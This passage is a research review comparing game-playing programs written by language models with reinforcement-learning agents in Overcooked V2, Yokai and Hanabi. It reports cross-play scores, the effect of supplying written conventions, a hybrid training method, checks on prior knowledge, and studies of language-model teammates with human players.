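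Language models still have this weakness, though. In the wide Test-Time kitchen, programs written by Claude Opus 5 scored 209 with copies of themselves and 120 with programs from other runs. Weaker models did much worse. In the simple Test-Time kitchen, programs written by GPT-5.6 Luna scored 54 with copies of themselves and 8 with others.

The programs' code helps explain the high scores. In one of Astra's programs for the simple Test-Time kitchen, the player who knows the recipe puts a marker on a counter and records which ingredient the partner adds to the pot. This player reuses signals that have worked, tries another if nothing happens, and starts again if the partner's responses change. The cook treats a change of signal during cooking as a possible correction, and can set the unwanted dish aside instead of delivering it.

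A program that plays only with a copy of itself has little need for such precautions, because both can use the same code from the start. The self-play tests therefore gave the model little reason to include them. It probably added them because it was told to prepare for strangers. In one run, Fable also wrote a small pool of test partners, including some that read signals differently and some that moved at half speed. It then limited how many dishes the cook could deliver on a guess, although this lowered the score with one test partner from 165 to about 153.

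Both the newer models and the time for revision contributed to the improvement over Hayler and colleagues' results. Even the programs Astra wrote in a single answer beat the best reinforcement-learning method in nine of ten tests across the three games. Across three models, the revised programs scored higher in cross-play than single-answer programs in 25 of 30 comparisons.

### Yokai

In Yokai, players try to group all the cards by colour. On each turn, a player looks privately at two face-down cards, moves one card, and either reveals or places a hint card, which is often ambiguous. Players can end the game early for a much higher score, but they lose if any colour is still split up.

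*The Yōkai Learning Environment* (Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues, 2026) proposed the game Yōkai as a test because several methods were already close to perfect in cross-play at Hanabi. Those methods did worse at Yōkai. For example, when the list of relabellings that Other-Play needs contained only the colours, agents from separate runs averaged 2.1 points together. Adding rotations of the board raised this to 4.8, still below the 6.6 that agents averaged with their own copies.

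The language models received no such list. This table compares their programs with the best earlier cross-play score in each version:

| Version | Best earlier method, other runs | Astra, own copy | Astra, other runs | Fable, own copy | Fable, other runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nine cards, seen cards stay visible | 4.8 | 7.5 | 7.3 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Nine cards, from memory | 0.3 | 6.3 | 6.5 | 7.1 | 6.9 |
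| Sixteen cards, seen cards stay visible | 0.0 | 8.2 | 8.0 | 8.4 | 8.0 |

In the second and third versions, the earlier methods had barely learned to play, so their low scores are weak evidence about coordination. The first version is a fairer comparison, and there the programs scored almost as well after changing partners.

Five people averaged 5.7 points over 25 games of the memory version, a figure Ruhdorfer and colleagues offer only as a rough guide. The programs scored higher, but this isn't good evidence that they coordinate better than people, because a program can store every colour it has seen, while a person has to remember them.

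One of Astra's programs also learns from its partner without relying on a code. If the partner looks at two cards and then puts them side by side, the program treats this as a sign that their colours may match. It uses this guess for planning, but it gives those cards extra priority when choosing what to inspect next and doesn't treat the guess as certain when deciding whether to end the game.

### Hanabi with the players' own rules

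Chirra and colleagues ran the Hanabi experiment with and without H-Group's written conventions for beginners. They then tested the programs with the human-trained bots and with the Will-Hanabi bot, which follows those conventions.

| Agent | Own copy | Other runs | Human-trained bots | Will-Hanabi bot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Astra, no conventions supplied | 19.69 | 19.43 | 17.02 | 12.09 |
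| Astra, conventions supplied | 21.53 | 21.11 | 17.87 | 19.98 |
| Fable, no conventions supplied | 20.55 | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| Fable, conventions supplied | 21.81 | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
| Hybrid with Astra's programs | 24.28 | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |
| Hybrid with Fable's programs | 24.31 | 23.98 | 20.98 | 21.69 |

Even without the conventions, Fable's programs scored 14.87 with the Will-Hanabi bot, while no reinforcement-learning agent in the comparison reached 6. With the conventions, the programs scored 20.25, close to the 21.05 that the bot averages with a copy of itself. People often agree on conventions before they play, so supplying them is fair, but the higher score then measures how well the programs follow known rules rather than how well they work out a stranger's.

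The conventions didn't clearly help with the human-trained bots. Astra's score rose slightly and Fable's fell slightly, and both changes could be due to chance. Dizdarević and colleagues point out that the players in their recordings mix and adapt many H-Group techniques. A program that follows only the beginners' rules may not match them closely.

A model also has to be capable enough to turn the rules into working code. When playing with copies of themselves, GPT-5.6 Luna's programs averaged 13.82 without the conventions and only 1.54 with them.

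The finesse, a three-player move in which one player uses an odd-looking hint to tell another to play a card, is a harder test. Astra's programs almost never tried it without the conventions, but when given them, the programs started 43% of the available finesses and completed 32%. The Will-Hanabi bot started 56.5% and completed 48%. Finesses were available on fewer than 1% of turns, so they have little effect on the average score.

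### A neural network that learns from the program

When paired with copies of themselves, the programs still scored about three points lower than the best neural networks did. Chirra and colleagues suspect that it is hard to write code that keeps track of everything a long game reveals about the hidden cards. Neural networks learn to do this over billions of steps, but ordinary self-play gives them no way to use written rules.

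The hybrid combines the two. A neural network trains by self-play with a high entropy setting, and at each turn the training software also checks which move the program would make. Training tries to reduce

$$L_{\text{self-play}} + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\big[-\ln A(a_{\text{code}} \mid h)\big]$$

The first term falls as the network gets better at self-play. In the second term, $h$ is everything the player has seen, $a_{\text{code}}$ is the program's move, and $A(a_{\text{code}} \mid h)$ is the probability the network gives to that move. The researchers set the weight $\lambda$ to 0.2. Before weighting, the penalty is 0.69 if the network gives the program's move a probability of 50%, and 4.6 if the probability is 1%.

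This resembles the methods that keep self-play close to a clone of human players, but the model here comes from a page of written rules instead of thousands of recorded games. The network can depart from the program when another move earns enough extra points, but an unrelated private code would incur a large penalty.

The hybrid with Astra's programs averaged 21.97 points with the Will-Hanabi bot, more than the bot averages with a copy of itself. With the human-trained bots, the hybrid scored about four points more than Astra's programs alone. Self-play made the hybrid stronger without replacing the conventions, as it did for the Diplomacy agents that started from human games.

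### The same models with a different aim

To see why weaker models did worse with other programs, Chirra and colleagues repeated the Overcooked V2 experiment, but told the models to maximize the score each program earned when paired with a copy of itself. They kept the version that did best on that score. The models, tools and time limit stayed the same.

The more capable models wrote programs that scored higher with their own copies, but their scores fell further when the researchers paired programs from different runs. The original instructions had a different aim, and with them the more capable models had written programs that scored higher with those from other runs.

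This is the clearest evidence in these studies that the aim itself causes much of the trouble. In both conditions, the models had learned from the same human text and their programs were ordinary code, so neither ignorance of human conventions nor the use of neural networks can explain the difference. A more capable model is better at finding the private codes that raise $S(A, A)$.

The experiment changed both the instructions and the rule for choosing the final version, so it can't show how much each contributed. It also doesn't separate two possible causes of the weakness, arbitrary conventions and unfamiliar situations.

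A language model can respond to an instruction to work well with unfamiliar partners, even when it can test its program only by pairing it with a copy. An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent learns only from its score, so researchers have to build that aim into its training, for example by shuffling labels or varying its partners.

### How much did the models already know?

These games may have appeared in the models' training text. When Chirra and colleagues asked the models about Overcooked V2, Fable could name all six test kitchens but couldn't draw any of them accurately. Astra couldn't name any of the six or explain what made them difficult, yet its programs beat every earlier method in all six. Memorized solutions are therefore unlikely to explain its results there.

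The researchers also designed two new kitchens, Block Grid and Pipeline Cook. In Block Grid, self-play agents scored 90 with their own copies and 31 with agents from other runs, while Astra's programs scored 74 and 66. In Pipeline Cook, self-play agents scored 80 and 36, and Astra's programs scored 81 and 77. When paired with their own copies, the self-play agents did about as well as the programs or better, but they did far worse with unfamiliar partners.

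Prior knowledge probably matters more in Hanabi. Without seeing the conventions, the four models tested earned 83% to 89% of the points on questions about H-Group's beginner rules, but only 42% to 75% on worked examples. Fable's score of 14.87 with the Will-Hanabi bot may therefore partly reflect rules it had already learned. Knowing those rules would still help it play with a person who follows them, but the score wouldn't show that it can work out unfamiliar ones.

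Astra and Fable come from different companies, and their programs also worked well together. Their training text probably overlaps, though, so they could share habits that people don't have. The good results with the Will-Hanabi bot suggest that shared habits aren't the full explanation, because human players wrote the bot's conventions. But a bot that follows fixed rules can't show how a person would react to an unexpected move.

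### Tests with people

Chirra and colleagues didn't test their programs with live players, but other researchers have tested language-model teammates with people in Overcooked, where speed is a problem because both cooks move at the same time. In *Leveraging Dual Process Theory in Language Agent Framework*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) first had models choose each action alone in a burger-making version of the game. All did worse than a simple hand-written program. The more capable models tended to respond too slowly, and the faster ones often chose useless actions.

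In the researchers' own agent, a hand-written program makes the cook's quick decisions, while a language model monitors the game in the background, writes notes about the partner's habits and adjusts the program's rules. In the human test, the researchers compared this agent with a version that took no notes on its partner and with two standard ways of prompting a model, ReAct and Reflexion. All four used the small model GPT-4o-mini and a hand-written program for quick decisions.

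Seventy-one students took part, and the analysis included 68 of them. Each played in one of two kitchens and had two games with each agent. The agents appeared in random order.

| Teammate | New Counter Circuit (36 people) | New Asymmetric Advantages (32 people) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ReAct | 99 | 115 |
| Reflexion | 98 | 120 |
| New agent without notes on its partner | 103 | 152 |
| New agent | 112 | 161 |

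The full agent had the highest average in both kitchens. Most of its lead in the second kitchen came from features it shared with the simpler version. The notes on the partner added eight or nine points in each kitchen, but the standard errors were five to eight points, so that gain could be chance. People ranked the full agent first in New Counter Circuit but preferred the simpler version in New Asymmetric Advantages, where it did slightly more of the work.

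This study can't show whether language models make better teammates than self-play agents, because it included no self-play agent. The model was also far weaker than those available in late 2026, so the scores are a poor guide to what newer models could do.

A smaller study, *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), recruited 20 volunteers, nearly all of them new to Overcooked. Its method turns a language model's reasoning into a decision tree for playing the game. The researchers left an earlier agent, ProAgent, out of the human test because consulting a language model before every action made it too slow for live play. Programs like Astra's and Fable's avoid that delay because the model finishes its work before the game begins.
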